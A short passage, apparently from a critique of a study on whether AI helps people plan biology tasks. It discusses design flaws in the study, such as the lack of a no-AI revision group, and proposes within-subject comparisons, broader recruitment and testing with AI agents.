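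The design also makes the results for revised plans hard to interpret. Participants wrote a plan without AI on the first day and improved it with AI for up to four hours on the second. No group revised its plans without AI, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra time. A better design would give each person two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, in random order. Comparing people with themselves would also make the large differences in experience among specialists less of a problem.

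Finding enough participants is difficult but possible. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. A similar effort could recruit novices, biology graduates and experienced specialists to do the same harmless tasks. The researchers should report average scores and how many people in each group complete the whole sequence. They should also let participants use agents, not just chatbots, because real attackers can already use them.
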